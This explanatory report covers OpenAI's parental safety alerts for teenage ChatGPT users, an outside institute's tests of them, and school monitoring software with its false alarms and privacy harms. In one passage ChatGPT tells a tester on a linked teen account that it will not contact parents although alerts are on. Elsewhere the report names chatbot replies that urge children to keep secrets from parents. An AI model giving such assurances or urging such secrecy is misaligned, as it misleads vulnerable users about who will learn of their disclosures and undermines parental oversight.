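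His parents asked the court to make OpenAI tell parents whenever a minor expresses suicidal thoughts. The Los Angeles Times (2025) reported that the company did not refer self-harm cases to the police at the time either, out of respect for users' privacy. The alerts it later built are narrower than what the parents requested, because OpenAI decides which cases are serious enough to warrant an alert.

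### From a message to an alert

OpenAI launched the controls on 29 September 2025 and describes how they work in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) and a help page, *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*.

1. A parent or a teenager sends an invitation, and the other accepts it. A parent can link to several teenagers, but a teenager can link to only one parent or guardian at a time.
2. Software looks for signs in the teenager's messages that they may be thinking about harming themselves.
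3. A small team of trained reviewers looks at what the software has picked out and decides whether the concern is serious.
4. If it is, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message or phone notification. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and may include links to support.
5. Either side can unlink the accounts at any time, which stops the alerts. If the teenager does it, OpenAI tells the parent.
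6. When ChatGPT identifies the teenager as 18 or older, OpenAI ends the link and tells both of them.

Parents can also change some settings, such as the hours when ChatGPT is unavailable. They can't get a transcript through any of these controls, and OpenAI's support staff won't provide one even after an alert.

Because Tom has to accept the link, he knows that his father might hear from OpenAI. But ChatGPT may tell him otherwise. When the Youth AI Safety Institute tested a linked account registered to a 16-year-old, ChatGPT told the tester that it wouldn't contact parents, although alerts were switched on. OpenAI sends the alerts, not the chatbot, but few 16-year-olds would draw that distinction. A teenager who confided in ChatGPT after that answer would have good reason to feel tricked if their mother then got an email.

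The human reviewers should prevent some false alarms, since a person can tell an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* from a threat. OpenAI accepts that it will still send some, and considers that better than failing to alert a parent. But reviewers can't catch a case that the software doesn't flag. Human review also limits Tom's privacy in a slightly odd way, since a stranger at OpenAI may read chats that his father can't. OpenAI uses teenagers' chats to train its models by default, though a linked parent can turn that off.

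The limit of one parent per teenager could also matter. If Tom's parents live apart, he may be staying with his mother on the night OpenAI emails his father.

### Violence and eating disorders

In July 2026 OpenAI began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account over violence. An English update to the Swedish version of its launch post, *Vi presenterar föräldrainställningar* (2025), lists what should not count, including fiction, gaming, political discussion and general anger. Tom's complaints on Wednesday about his father should therefore not trigger an alert.

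OpenAI consulted Moonshot, an organisation that works to prevent online violence. In OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026), Moonshot's chief executive, Vidhya Ramalingam, says that telling parents about a serious concern, "with a route to more context", is a critical first step. If parents can't see any of the conversation, they have less context than that phrase suggests.

A ban is also a late point to tell a parent. OpenAI has since started rolling out alerts for two earlier steps, when ChatGPT ends a conversation over a serious concern about violence and when it temporarily suspends an account.

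The next alerts covered eating disorders. On 18 August OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of safeguards and study features that it turns on for users aged 13 to 17. OpenAI promised the alerts in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), and NBC Palm Springs (2026) reported that they would arrive in the coming weeks. They went live on 10 September, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute, which criticises OpenAI for not telling parents when the new features started. A parent who had read the announcement could have taken the absence of an alert as good news during the 23 days before the alerts were working.

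These alerts cover ordinary chats but not Work or Codex, ChatGPT's modes for longer tasks and programming, so a teenager who asked about purging in Work would not trigger one.

OpenAI describes no difference between the alerts for a 13-year-old and those for a 17-year-old. That seems right for a threat to life, because the danger is no smaller at 17. The same alert is less clearly right for both ages when a teenager has started skipping meals, since a 17-year-old is better able to see a doctor on her own.

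### Four personas and no alerts

The Youth AI Safety Institute wanted to find out how much a teenager would have to say before OpenAI told a parent, so it set up the dozen-plus linked accounts that produced no alerts. The testers used free accounts, linked each one before its first conversation, and divided them evenly among four invented teenagers.

| Persona | Crisis |
|---|---|
| Amara, 14 | Suicidal thoughts after learning that her boyfriend is cheating; lives with an abusive father |
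| Priya, 13 | Self-harm since the age of 10, with a diagnosis of depression |
| Vivian, 17 | Restrictive eating, after earlier residential treatment |
| Elise, 16 | Purging, which she has hidden from her family for a year |

The testers ran conversations of 15, 30 and 45 minutes, as well as some of under five minutes. For two of the personas, they also ran one of 60 minutes. They disclosed the crisis explicitly in the first few exchanges and kept returning to it. Amara, for example, asked for a plan to end her life. Even the longest conversations produced no alert.

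The testers did receive four alerts from a different exercise, in which they sent long series of messages about many mental health conditions. They ran one series before ChatGPT for Teens launched and one after, each on a linked account registered to a 13-year-old. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which messages should prompt a crisis resource, such as a helpline.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
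|---|---|---|
| Messages sent | 990 | 450 |
| Messages that called for a crisis resource | 541 | 251 |
| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| When they arrived | Three hours and three days after the first crisis-level message | Both within an hour of testing on the subject |

Tech Times UK's headline, *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026), makes the second series sound worse than it was, because a parent needs to hear about each crisis rather than each message. The psychiatrists' list also covered problems for which OpenAI doesn't promise alerts, such as psychosis and substance use. A parent linked to the second account would have learned about both self-harm and disordered eating within an hour, which is roughly what OpenAI says it aims for.

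The first series is more worrying, because three days is far too long to wait if a child is in immediate danger. In the second, OpenAI sent no further alert on either subject, even though the testers kept writing about both. A parent who heard nothing more might reasonably conclude that the danger had passed.

ChatGPT did more than the alerts to involve adults. After the launch, it encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult in 94% of its replies to 201 messages that called for a crisis resource, up from 87% before. If a teenager takes that advice, their parents may learn more than they would from any alert, but Elise, who has spent a year hiding her illness, probably wouldn't take it.

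### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its account-linking process, Tech Times UK reported. While reviewing a draft of the assessment, OpenAI had told the testers about the three-hour wait after linking. An earlier help page, OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, doesn't mention a wait. The current one warns that the wait may be "up to a few hours".

The testers checked their records, found that they had linked some of the silent accounts for more than three hours, and stood by their conclusion. They don't say how many. If only two accounts had been linked that long, the lack of alerts could be bad luck, but if ten had, the wait would explain very little.

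Even if the wait explained every missing alert, it would still be a problem for families, because parents are likely to link accounts when something has just frightened them. If Tom's father noticed a scar on Saturday evening and they linked their accounts at nine, he might get no warning about what Tom typed at eleven. OpenAI doesn't say whether its reviewers later look back at messages from those first hours. OpenAI could at least show parents when alerts will start.

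### Does an alert depend on an account's history?

In the Youth AI Safety Institute's two exercises, the new accounts produced no alerts, and all the alerts it received came from accounts with a long record of sensitive conversations. The Institute infers that OpenAI responds to an account's history over time rather than to how serious any one message is.

If that is right, the system would suit a case like Adam Raine's, where warnings built up over months. It would work badly for Tom, who has used ChatGPT for essays and arguments with his father and mentions self-harm for the first time on Saturday. The Institute suggests that a teenager with months of homework chats may be no better protected than one with a new account, although it doesn't report testing an account with that kind of history.

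The dates don't fit the theory very well. One alert in the first series arrived three hours after the first crisis-level message, so that account can't have had weeks of earlier crisis conversations. In the second series, the self-harm alert came from a test on 28 August, three days after that round began. Unless the testers had used the account earlier, it had at most a few days of history.

The accounts that produced no alerts were also free, while those that produced alerts were paid. OpenAI doesn't describe alerts as a paid feature, but the test can't rule out a difference between free and paid accounts. Two of the four personas had eating disorders, and alerts for those began only partway through the second round.

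The long series also gave OpenAI's software many more chances to send an alert. The testers received four alerts from 792 crisis-level messages, or one for every 198. Suppose each such message had a 1-in-198 chance of triggering an alert, regardless of earlier messages. An account that sent 20 of them would have about a 10% chance of triggering an alert, and there would be about a one-in-five chance that 15 such accounts triggered none. The figures of 20 and 15 are hypothetical, and the real chance per message may be higher if OpenAI holds back repeat alerts. Still, accounts with a long series of messages could trigger more alerts even if the software didn't take their history into account.

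To test whether chat history affects alerts, a tester could link three groups of accounts to parent accounts a day in advance, all on free plans or all on paid ones. One group would have a month of homework chats, another a month of unhappy chats, and the third no history. Every account would then send the same message about self-harm. OpenAI could answer the question more easily by publishing what triggers an alert, as the Institute recommends. Very detailed rules would help teenagers avoid detection, but saying whether history counts would not.

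A tester described symptoms of psychosis to ChatGPT, then said it was a joke and asked ChatGPT to forget it. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it also recommended talking to an adult. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether such a request also affects the alerts.

The Youth AI Safety Institute, which ran the tests, takes money from philanthropy and from industry, including the makers of some of the products it evaluates, and says that it alone controls its findings. Its parent organisation, Common Sense Media, advised OpenAI on the original controls, and one of Common Sense Media's directors welcomed them in 2025 as "a good starting point". That relationship would be more likely to make the testers lenient towards OpenAI than harsh, although money from a competitor could have the opposite effect. Bias is less of a risk here than in an overall rating,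 because the testers only had to record whether an email arrived.

### A phone call within 15 minutes

The teen mental health apps that the Youth AI Safety Institute tested reached a parent or guardian much faster, and did so by phone. The Institute accepts that ChatGPT is a much larger, global product and may need a different system, but thinks that 15 minutes of explicit messages should trigger some kind of alert.

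If OpenAI emails Tom's mother at midnight, she may not read the email until breakfast, but a phone call could wake her. She could also ask the caller what to do next, and the caller could find out whether Tom is at home and whether anyone is with him.

OpenAI would find it hard to do this for every alert. A family that signs up for a mental health app expects some calls about mental health, and the company can plan its staffing around them. Most teenagers use ChatGPT for other things, so a larger share of its warnings is likely to be false. A mistaken call at midnight is also much more alarming than a mistaken email. OpenAI could reserve calls for the most urgent cases, such as a teenager who describes a plan for that night.

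A simpler improvement would be a button in the alert that lets parents confirm they have seen it. When OpenAI launched the controls, it was still working out when to contact emergency services if it could not reach a parent. Without some kind of confirmation, OpenAI can't know whether it has reached one.

### When the parent is the danger

Amara said that her father would kill her if ChatGPT contacted him, and added that this might be fine. Her mother died when Amara was 8, so the parent linked to her account would presumably be her father.

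If OpenAI's system had worked as designed, Amara's father would have received an alert about her. The Institute counts the lack of an alert for Amara's accounts as a failure, as it does for all the other accounts, but an ordinary alert could have been worse. She needed help from someone other than her father, and she would not have got it whether or not he was alerted.

A reviewer who read the whole conversation would see both dangers. Teenagers often say a parent will kill them when they mean the parent will be angry, so the reviewer would have to judge whether the teenager meant it literally, as doctors who treat teenagers sometimes must. In its public instructions, OpenAI doesn't describe any way for a reviewer to hold back an alert or send it to someone else.

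Amara can't easily protect herself either. She can unlink her account, but OpenAI will tell her father that she did, and he may want to know why. Adults have a better option called Trusted Contact, which lets them choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious suicide concern. Amara might choose an aunt or a friend's mother, but she can't use the feature until she is 18.

### What to put in an alert

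The Youth AI Safety Institute recommends that OpenAI add the time of the conversation and more detail to its alerts. An alert about Tom's message on Saturday could contain the following.

| Part of the alert | What Tom's parents would read |
|---|---|
| Time | 11:40 pm on Saturday |
| Category | Self-harm last winter, with recent thoughts of doing it again |
| Urgency | He didn't mention a plan, and ChatGPT didn't ask about one |
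| Advice | Go and see him now, ask calmly whether he is safe, and call this helpline if you are unsure |

Knowing the time helps Tom's parents decide whether to go upstairs or to think about what to say in the morning, and it takes away almost none of his privacy. The category shows whether a wound is new or from last winter, which matters more to them than a general label such as "self-harm".

The line on urgency needs careful wording, because parents could read "he didn't mention a plan" as "he has no plan". ChatGPT now asks fewer questions that might fill in such details. Before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, nearly all its replies to crisis-level messages included a question, often about whether the teenager was safe. After the launch, only 13% did. If ChatGPT doesn't ask, the reviewer has less information, and the alert should say so.

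An alert should not quote Tom. He may have written about self-harm and being gay in the same sentence, and a quotation would reveal both to his parents. They might also spend their conversation with him asking what he meant by a particular phrase. Unlike a 7-year-old, Tom can explain himself if asked.

An alert can also give parents too little information. OpenAI captions its sample alert for a banned account as "an important update about a child's ChatGPT account". If the real message begins like that, a parent could mistake it for a billing notice.

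After the first alert, OpenAI could send another if the teenager keeps writing about the danger, so that parents don't mistake silence for recovery. It could also tell Tom that an alert has gone out, though its help page doesn't mention doing this. He would then have a few minutes to prepare before his parents come to talk to him, or to go to them first. Those minutes could be dangerous if a teenager is about to act, so a reviewer might sometimes need to reach the parents before telling him.

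### Teenagers the alerts can't reach

Teenagers who haven't linked their account to a parent's still get the other safeguards in ChatGPT for Teens, but nobody receives an alert about them. The arrangement depends on teenagers giving their real age and connecting a parent, and Semafor points out that they have little incentive to do either. Many of those who refuse may have something to hide.

The Youth AI Safety Institute proposes that OpenAI either find a way to help these teenagers or require them to link to a parent. Requiring a link would bring in many families who have never opened the settings. It would also force Amara to link her account to her father's, and it would give teenagers who dislike the idea a strong reason to register as adults.

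Since January 2026, OpenAI has used a model to predict users' ages from signals such as how old the account is, when the person is active and what they talk about. If the model estimates that a user is under 18, OpenAI moves them to ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would also apply the teen settings when it was unsure of a user's age.

The Institute's adult-registered accounts stayed on the adult version even though its testers sent about 1,000 messages in more than 160 chats over seven days. They wrote about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework, and ChatGPT sometimes repeated their stated age of 13. The model may need more than a week of evidence, though it is hard to think of stronger evidence than these chats contained. A parent who saw ChatGPT talking to their child as a 13-year-old would naturally assume that the protections for 13-year-olds were on.

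Better age prediction could change how ChatGPT answers Tom, but it wouldn't produce an alert, because OpenAI still wouldn't know who his parents are. If ChatGPT wrongly identifies a linked teenager as 18 or older, the link disappears and alerts end early. The parent would be notified and could ask the teenager to link again.

OpenAI could reach some of these teenagers by opening a version of Trusted Contact to them. Tom might refuse to link to his father but agree to name his mother's sister, and Amara could name someone safe. Some would choose a friend of their own age, who might panic or promise to keep the secret, so OpenAI would have to insist on an adult and ask that adult to accept. Parents might object that someone outside the household could hear about their child's crisis before they did, but that seems better than leaving the teenager with no contact.

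## School monitoring software: what to flag and how often flags are wrong

ChatGPT's alerts to parents are just over a year old, and outsiders have only a few tests to judge them by. American schools have received similar alerts for much longer from software that scans what pupils write on school laptops and accounts, and some of the results are public.

The software is very common, but many parents don't know about it. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that campaigns for digital rights, surveyed teachers, parents and pupils in summer 2025. In its report, *Hand in Hand*, 89% of teachers and 87% of pupils said their school monitored pupils' online activity, but only 50% of parents said so.

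### How a flag reaches a parent

Gaggle, one of the largest school monitoring companies, covers about 6 million pupils in roughly 1,500 school districts. Bryan and Lurye (2025) describe how it works in *‘Why does my boyfriend hit me?’*, an investigation by the Seattle Times and the Associated Press.

1. Software scans what pupils type or search for on a school device at any hour, and on their own devices when they log in to a school account.
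2. If it detects a possible sign of self-harm, suicide, bullying or violence, it sends a screenshot to Gaggle's reviewers.
3. If a reviewer thinks the problem might be serious, Gaggle alerts the school. It phones if the danger seems imminent, and if nobody answers it may ask the police to check on the pupil.
4. The school decides whether to tell the parents. A counsellor in Vancouver, Washington, who gets three or four alerts a month, said the district contacts parents immediately in about half of cases.

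*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025) examined the websites of 14 monitoring companies in the first half of 2024. Ten said they used AI to flag pupils' activity, 12 monitored pupils around the clock, and only six mentioned a human review team. The table compares Gaggle with two competitors.

| | Gaggle | GoGuardian | Securly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text comes from | School accounts | School devices and accounts | School accounts and public posts |
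| Human review before the school hears | Yes, according to Bryan and Lurye | Yes | None mentioned |
| Separate platform for parents | None mentioned | None mentioned | Yes |

O'Daffer and colleagues list Gaggle among the companies without reviewers, probably because they relied on its website. A school that wants to know who will read its pupils' writing should ask the company to put the answer in the contract.

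GoGuardian's Beacon software flags signs of self-harm and threats. Stateline's *Computer programs monitor students’ every word in the name of safety* (2024) reports that in a Delaware district, Beacon flagged an elementary school pupil's search for "how to die", and a school counsellor got a phone call. Beacon sends different alerts depending on how urgent a case seems. The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides* reports that districts often rely on the police to check on pupils after hours.

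### Whether the software reads chatbot conversations

Gaggle has captured at least some of pupils' conversations with AI chatbots. The screenshots and files from Vancouver that Bryan and Lurye saw included excerpts from role-play with chatbots, along with poems and college essays.

It is hard to tell from companies' descriptions how much of a pupil's chatbot use they monitor. O'Daffer and colleagues sorted the monitored software into types such as Google Workspace, social media and web browsers, but had no separate type for chatbots. All three companies in the table said they monitored browsers, which could include a chatbot open in a tab. But a company might record only the page's address, or only the pupil's messages and not the chatbot's replies. Only one of the 14 companies, Netsweeper, said it monitored smartphone apps.

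Tom's school might get an alert if he wrote Saturday's message on his school laptop, but probably not if he wrote it on his phone.

Some chatbots made for schools, such as Khanmigo, do their own flagging. *The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes an unusual extra step in Alongside, a wellness chatbot. When its software detects a risk, the chatbot tells the pupil it is concerned and asks, "did I get that right?" If the pupil says yes, the chatbot asks what is happening and notifies school staff. If the pupil says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team reads the chat within 24 hours.

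Asking the pupil first lets one who was quoting a song clear up the mistake before an adult hears about it, and gives one who confirms the danger some part in telling someone. But a frightened pupil may deny the danger, and a day is a long time to wait in that case. Neolth, another school app, aims to have a flag reviewed by a clinician and sent to the school in about 30 minutes, according to *A Digital Mental Health Solution to Improve Social, Emotional, and Learning Skills*.

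### Two-thirds of the alerts in Lawrence

Schools and companies rarely publish how many alerts are false, but the Associated Press obtained figures for Lawrence, Kansas, through a public records request (Lurye, 2025, *Schools are using AI to spy on students*). Gaggle alerted the district to more than 1,200 incidents in 10 months. School officials judged almost two-thirds to be non-issues, including over 200 that came from homework.

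One pupil said Gaggle had flagged her for editing a friend's college essay that contained the words "mental health". The school called members of a photography class to the principal's office over suspected nudity in their pictures. The software had already deleted the pictures from their school accounts, so they had to use their own backups to show that it was wrong.

These errors got past Gaggle's reviewers, who are supposed to remove them. A reviewer who sees one screenshot and doesn't know the pupil may prefer to send a doubtful case and let the school decide. District officials could also make mistakes, such as dismissing a real problem after a short talk with a pupil who denies it. The records can't show how many pupils in danger triggered no alert.

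In one year, monitoring software in Vancouver's school district flagged nearly 2,200 pupils, about 10% of the total. At one arts school it flagged about one in four, perhaps because pupils there write more fiction. One of them was flagged for a short story with a mildly violent scene.

Harmless reading can trigger flags too. Software flagged pupils for visiting pages with the text of Genesis or *Romeo and Juliet*, according to public records described by the Knight Institute. Tom's essay on Monday could also trigger a flag.

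The Lawrence school district stopped using Gaggle while pupils were suing the district over it. The district now uses ManagedMethods, which Smith's *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* describes as offering the same kind of surveillance.

### What supporters credit the software with

School officials in Lawrence say Gaggle detected dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence. The Vancouver counsellor said families often don't know a child is struggling, and an alert "opens that door". In a district near Seattle, a middle school pupil who may have been trafficked wrote messages knowing that staff would read them through Gaggle. The former superintendent called this the pupil's way of asking for help.

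The companies make much larger claims. Gaggle estimates that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023, News From The States reports. Securly's *How Student Wellness Monitoring Is Helping Schools Save Lives* says the company has documented more than 2,000 cases in which an alert was needed to save a pupil in crisis. GoGuardian says counties that use its software have 26% lower youth suicide rates.

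Some of these cases are surely real, but the totals are hard to believe as they stand. To count lives saved, a company has to know which pupils would have died without an alert. GoGuardian's comparison would need to account for other differences between counties, such as how many counsellors their schools employ.

Results from single districts are moving but not much stronger evidence. Littleton Public Schools in Colorado, which pays a full-time employee to investigate alerts, had six suicides in the four years before the pandemic and two since, according to a supporter's account in EdTech Magazine (2025). If the risk had never changed and the two periods were equally long, eight deaths would still split six to two, or more unevenly in the same direction, about one time in seven. Districts are also likely to buy the software after an unusually bad few years, and deaths would probably have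 fallen after that anyway.

RAND, a research organisation, studied how schools use these programs in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024). K-12 Dive reports that in interviews, school staff and health care providers described pupils at imminent risk of suicide whom the software had identified and the school's other programmes would have missed. These accounts are good evidence that alerts sometimes work, but they can't show how often. Overall, RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks.

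RAND researchers wrote in Time that nobody had followed up flagged pupils to see whether they had been in danger, or looked for pupils in danger whom the software hadn't flagged. A study that did both would help settle how often the software is wrong.

### 100,000 teenagers, 500 in danger

Even a very accurate detector will send many false alarms if few of the people it checks are in danger. Suppose a company monitors 100,000 teenagers, 500 of whom are in acute danger. If its software catches 90% of those 500 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,500, it will flag 450 teenagers correctly and 995 wrongly.

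If monitoring software wrongly flags 1% of 99,500 safe teenagers, it sends 995 false alerts. If it also sends 450 correct alerts, only 31% of its alerts are right. If the company reduced the share wrongly flagged to 0.1% and the software still sent the 450 correct alerts, there would be about 100 false alerts, and 82% of all alerts would be right.

The company could also keep the first detector and hire reviewers. Suppose they dismiss 90% of the false alarms but mistakenly dismiss 5% of the real cases.

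| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Share of alerts that are right | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% wrongly flagged | 450 | 995 | 31% | 50 |
| 0.1% wrongly flagged | 450 | About 100 | 82% | 50 |
| 1% wrongly flagged, then human review | About 428 | About 100 | 81% | About 72 |

Human reviewers improve the alerts about as much as a detector ten times better would, but they miss 22 more teenagers in danger. They also can't find the 50 the software never showed them. Review takes time, and it means strangers read the private writing of 995 teenagers who were in no danger.

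By Gaggle's own figures, its software analysed 28 billion items and flagged 162 million for review, or about one in 173. If a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each, the work would take 1.35 million hours, and 30 seconds is little time to find out whether a violent paragraph belongs to a short story. A counsellor could ask the pupil. Vancouver pays $328,036 for three years of Gaggle, about the cost of one extra counsellor.

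These hypothetical error rates are per teenager, but software usually checks individual messages. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of harmless messages, a teenager who sent 1,000 of them in a year would have a 63% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the errors were independent. A company that advertises 99.9% accuracy should say whether that figure is per message or per teenager.

The share of alerts that are correct also depends on age. If only 50 of 100,000 seven-year-olds were in acute danger, the first detector would send 45 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only 4% would be right. False alerts matter less for Ida because her parents can check the conversation themselves. Alerts about teenagers need to be more accurate because parents like Tom's can't check without intruding on their child's privacy.

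### What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alert depends largely on who receives it. A child may be embarrassed for an evening if a parent asks whether he is all right, but the same mistake can be far worse when it reaches the police.

In August 2023, friends of a 13-year-old girl in Tennessee teased her about her tanned skin and called her Mexican. She replied in a school chat that on Thursday "we kill all the Mexico's". Gaggle's software flagged it, and police arrested her that morning. According to her mother, officers strip-searched her and she spent the night in a cell. A court ordered eight weeks of house arrest. Tennessee law requires schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police immediately. Gaggle's chief executive told the Associated Press that the school should have treated the message as "a teachable moment".

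The software correctly detected a violent sentence but couldn't identify it as a stupid joke. According to Lurye, the adults who could have asked about it didn't do so in time.

Police can also be the first to respond when a pupil is suicidal. RAND researchers found that many schools send suicide alerts straight to the police at weekends and on holidays because no staff are available. In Polk County, Florida, the school safety programme received nearly 500 alerts over four years, leading to 72 involuntary hospital examinations. Some of these examinations may have saved lives, but a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center told the Associated Press that many children remember them as traumatic.

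Schools often use monitoring software bought for safety to discipline pupils as well. In CDT's 2022 survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped identify pupils for discipline, while 54% said it had connected pupils with a counsellor, therapist or social worker, Education Week (2022) reported. These are shares of teachers, so they don't mean that most alerts end in punishment. RAND researchers heard of a school that suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of sending them to a counsellor.

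False alarms can also lead to missed cases, because pupils learn to avoid being flagged, and a pupil who is thinking about suicide can do the same. An Oklahoma teenager, Zoe Reiland, stopped searching for anything personal on her school laptop, including questions about her period, after she found out about Gaggle. "I was too scared to be curious," she said. The Vancouver counsellor noticed that pupils find a workaround once they know the software is flagging them.

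### Correct alerts that out a pupil

At least six pupils in the Vancouver documents had written about being gay or transgender, or about gender dysphoria, and the screenshots may have outed them to school officials. In Durham, North Carolina, an LGBTQ+ advocate told the school board that a self-harm alert had led to a pupil being outed to an unsupportive family. Most staff there had found Gaggle helpful, but the board voted to stop using it in 2023.

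CDT's surveys suggest that these aren't isolated cases.

| Survey | Who was asked | Share reporting that they or another pupil they know had been outed |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Pupils at schools with monitoring | 13% |
| 2023 | Pupils at schools with monitoring | 19% |
| 2023 | LGBTQ+ pupils | 29% |

The 2023 figure for all pupils comes from CDT's *Off Task* (2023), and the one for LGBTQ+ pupils comes from PinkNews' *AI in schools puts LGBTQ+ students at risk, new study reveals* (2023). In 2025, CDT found that outing remained a significant problem but had not become more common since the 2023–24 school year.

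These percentages measure how many pupils have heard that the software can out someone, not how many it has outed. If one boy is outed in a school of 1,000 and 190 pupils hear about it, 19% of the school could truthfully say yes. Pupils may also be wrong about how the news got out. Even so, a gay teenager deciding what to type will act on what they have heard.

Better detection wouldn't have prevented the pupil's outing in Durham. If the pupil had written about self-harm, the alert was correct. A screenshot or quotation can include private details unrelated to the danger. The company could avoid this by having the reviewer write a short description instead.

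Screenshots can also reach the wrong people. Vancouver accidentally gave reporters access to almost 3,500 unredacted pupil documents, which anyone with a link could open. Gaggle's links now require a login after 72 hours, but stay open until then so that a counsellor woken at night can respond quickly from a phone. Using a written description instead of a screenshot would also reduce what a leak reveals.

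### Error rates in chatbot conversations

Most school monitoring software was built to check searches, emails and documents. But a teenager talking to a chatbot may reveal a danger over 40 messages, none of which looks serious on its own.

*YouthSafe* (2025) tested existing safety models on young people's exchanges with generative AI. The models had moderately acceptable precision (the share of flags that are right) but consistently low recall (the share of risky exchanges they catch). The invented detector that catches 90% is therefore better than the models available at that time. The researchers also trained their own model on such exchanges. It did significantly better, but it could still do worse on real conversations that differ from its training data.

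*Beyond Simulations* (2026) gives error rates from 20,000 real sessions with Ash, a mental health chatbot with a separate safety classifier for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm. Clinicians reviewed suspicious sessions that the classifier had not flagged and confirmed 80 real cases. They also found six cases in a random sample of 600 sessions. If that 1% rate held across all 20,000 sessions, about 200 had such content and the classifier missed 40% of them. Six cases are too few for a reliable estimate, and the true share missed could easily be half that.

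In 77 of the 80 sessions the classifier missed, the chatbot still gave the user crisis resources. But if a company relied on this classifier to alert parents, parents wouldn't hear about any of the 80. The company could miss fewer cases by also sending a conversation for review whenever its chatbot recommends a helpline.

The study wasn't specifically about teenagers, and people who open a mental health app may state their problems more plainly than Tom would during an argument about his father. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) addresses this difficulty more directly by testing chatbots in longer conversations with simulated 13- to 17-year-olds who behave in different ways. It warns that a chatbot may answer a single question safely but miss the same risk when a teenager reveals it indirectly or gradually.

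### What a flag has to decide

A useful flag needs a category, because each danger calls for different help. The following is one reasonable division.

| Category | What should count | Who should hear first |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm or suicide | Current thoughts, a plan or recent injury | A parent, unless the parent is a danger |
| Abuse | Someone hits, threatens or sexually touches the child | A trained school or child protection worker, never the person accused |
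| Grooming | An older person asks for pictures, secrecy or a meeting | A parent, then the police |
| Violence | A target, a weapon or a date | A parent and the school, with the police if an attack seems close |
| Eating disorder | Purging, or restriction that continues for weeks | A parent, with advice on seeing a doctor |
| The chatbot's own behaviour | Replies that urge secrecy or discourage the child from seeing other people | A parent and the company |

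School software is least prepared for the last category, because its makers designed it to look for problems in what pupils write. A child who has become dependent on a chatbot may type nothing alarming. The evidence is in the chatbot's replies, such as "you don't need to tell your mum", so the detector has to read both sides of the conversation. Since the chatbot is at fault, parents shouldn't have to rely on its maker alone to report the problem.

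Severity and immediacy also need separate judgements. Tom's message on Saturday is serious but mentions no plan. A teenager who writes that she has pills and will take them tonight needs help within minutes. An eating disorder can be as dangerous as either and still leave a parent time to book an appointment and think about what to say.

The company should then set its tolerance for error accordingly. For a plan for tonight, calling a parent makes sense even if two in three such calls are mistaken. For skipped lunches, that error rate would annoy families for little benefit, so the company could wait for more evidence. An alert to the police should require the strongest evidence, and a person should first try to speak to the child or a parent if there is time.

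### One message or a pattern

Research on school data supports waiting for a pattern of problems before flagging a child. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* used records from Bark, a company whose free school software covered more than 5 million children. In those records, several less serious problems together, such as bullying and low mood, predicted a later severe alert. Because the monitoring software generated that alert, the study is better evidence about what precedes alarming messages than about what precedes suicide attempts.

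A system that looks for patterns has to store earlier signals. Four of the 14 companies in O'Daffer and colleagues' study give individual pupils a "wellness" or "risk" score. If scores are kept, a bad month at 13 could affect how a teacher treats a pupil at 15, and the scores could leak. A company could limit both risks by letting signals expire after a few weeks and, until then, using them only to decide whether a new message deserves review.

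One message should be enough to trigger a flag when it describes immediate danger. When the danger is less immediate, experts disagree about how long to wait, as they did over a passing mention of suicide in Yu and colleagues' study.

Teenagers could help correct wrong flags. *From "Fail Fast" to "Mature Safely"* (2026) describes MOSafely, a dashboard whose designers first worked with 20 adolescents. Teenagers upload their own social media messages, see which ones the AI has labelled risky, and change labels they think are wrong. Some would mark a real danger as harmless, so a company shouldn't let a correction cancel an urgent alert. But the software's makers should believe teenagers when many of them say it wrongly flags the same joke.

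### Sensitive but not dangerous

A student might ask a chatbot how people know they are gay. The question is private and may be very important to the student, but it doesn't indicate danger. Questions about periods, contraception, losing faith or a crush on a teacher usually don't either. Monitoring software should detect these subjects mainly to keep them out of alerts.

A simple test for flagging a conversation is whether an adult needs to act soon to prevent serious harm. A student's question about whether he has to tell anyone he is gay doesn't meet that test. If he writes that his father has found out and is threatening him, the software should flag the conversation as abuse. The alert can include that he is afraid of someone at home without giving the reason, and it shouldn't go to his father.

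The software should respond to despair or a suicide plan from an LGBTQ+ teenager as it would from anyone else, but it should not treat questions about sexuality or gender identity as a warning sign. LGBTQ+ teenagers do have a higher risk of depression and suicidal thoughts, but flagging these questions would catch many who are fine and punish them for looking for information. It would also discourage those who are not fine from asking, and they may have nowhere else to ask.

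Schools could check for this before buying by giving the software a few hundred harmless questions in matched pairs, such as "How do I know if I like boys?" typed by an invented boy and by an invented girl, and counting the flags. If the boys' versions triggered more flags, the company would have a specific fault to fix. The test wouldn't require anyone to read real pupils' messages.

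## Monitoring apps on a child's phone and their effect on trust

Schools monitor the accounts and laptops they provide, and parents can buy similar software for a child's own phone. Some of it now covers AI chatbots. Because these apps work from outside the chatbot, they can show conversations that OpenAI or Meta has chosen not to share with parents.

### Three ways into a conversation

BrightCanary uses a keyboard that parents install on their child's iPhone. *How Parents Can Monitor AI Companion Apps* (Paredes, 2025), a guide on the company's website, says the keyboard analyses what the child types in every app, including chatbots. Parents get summaries of the conversations and real-time alerts about subjects such as drugs and self-harm.

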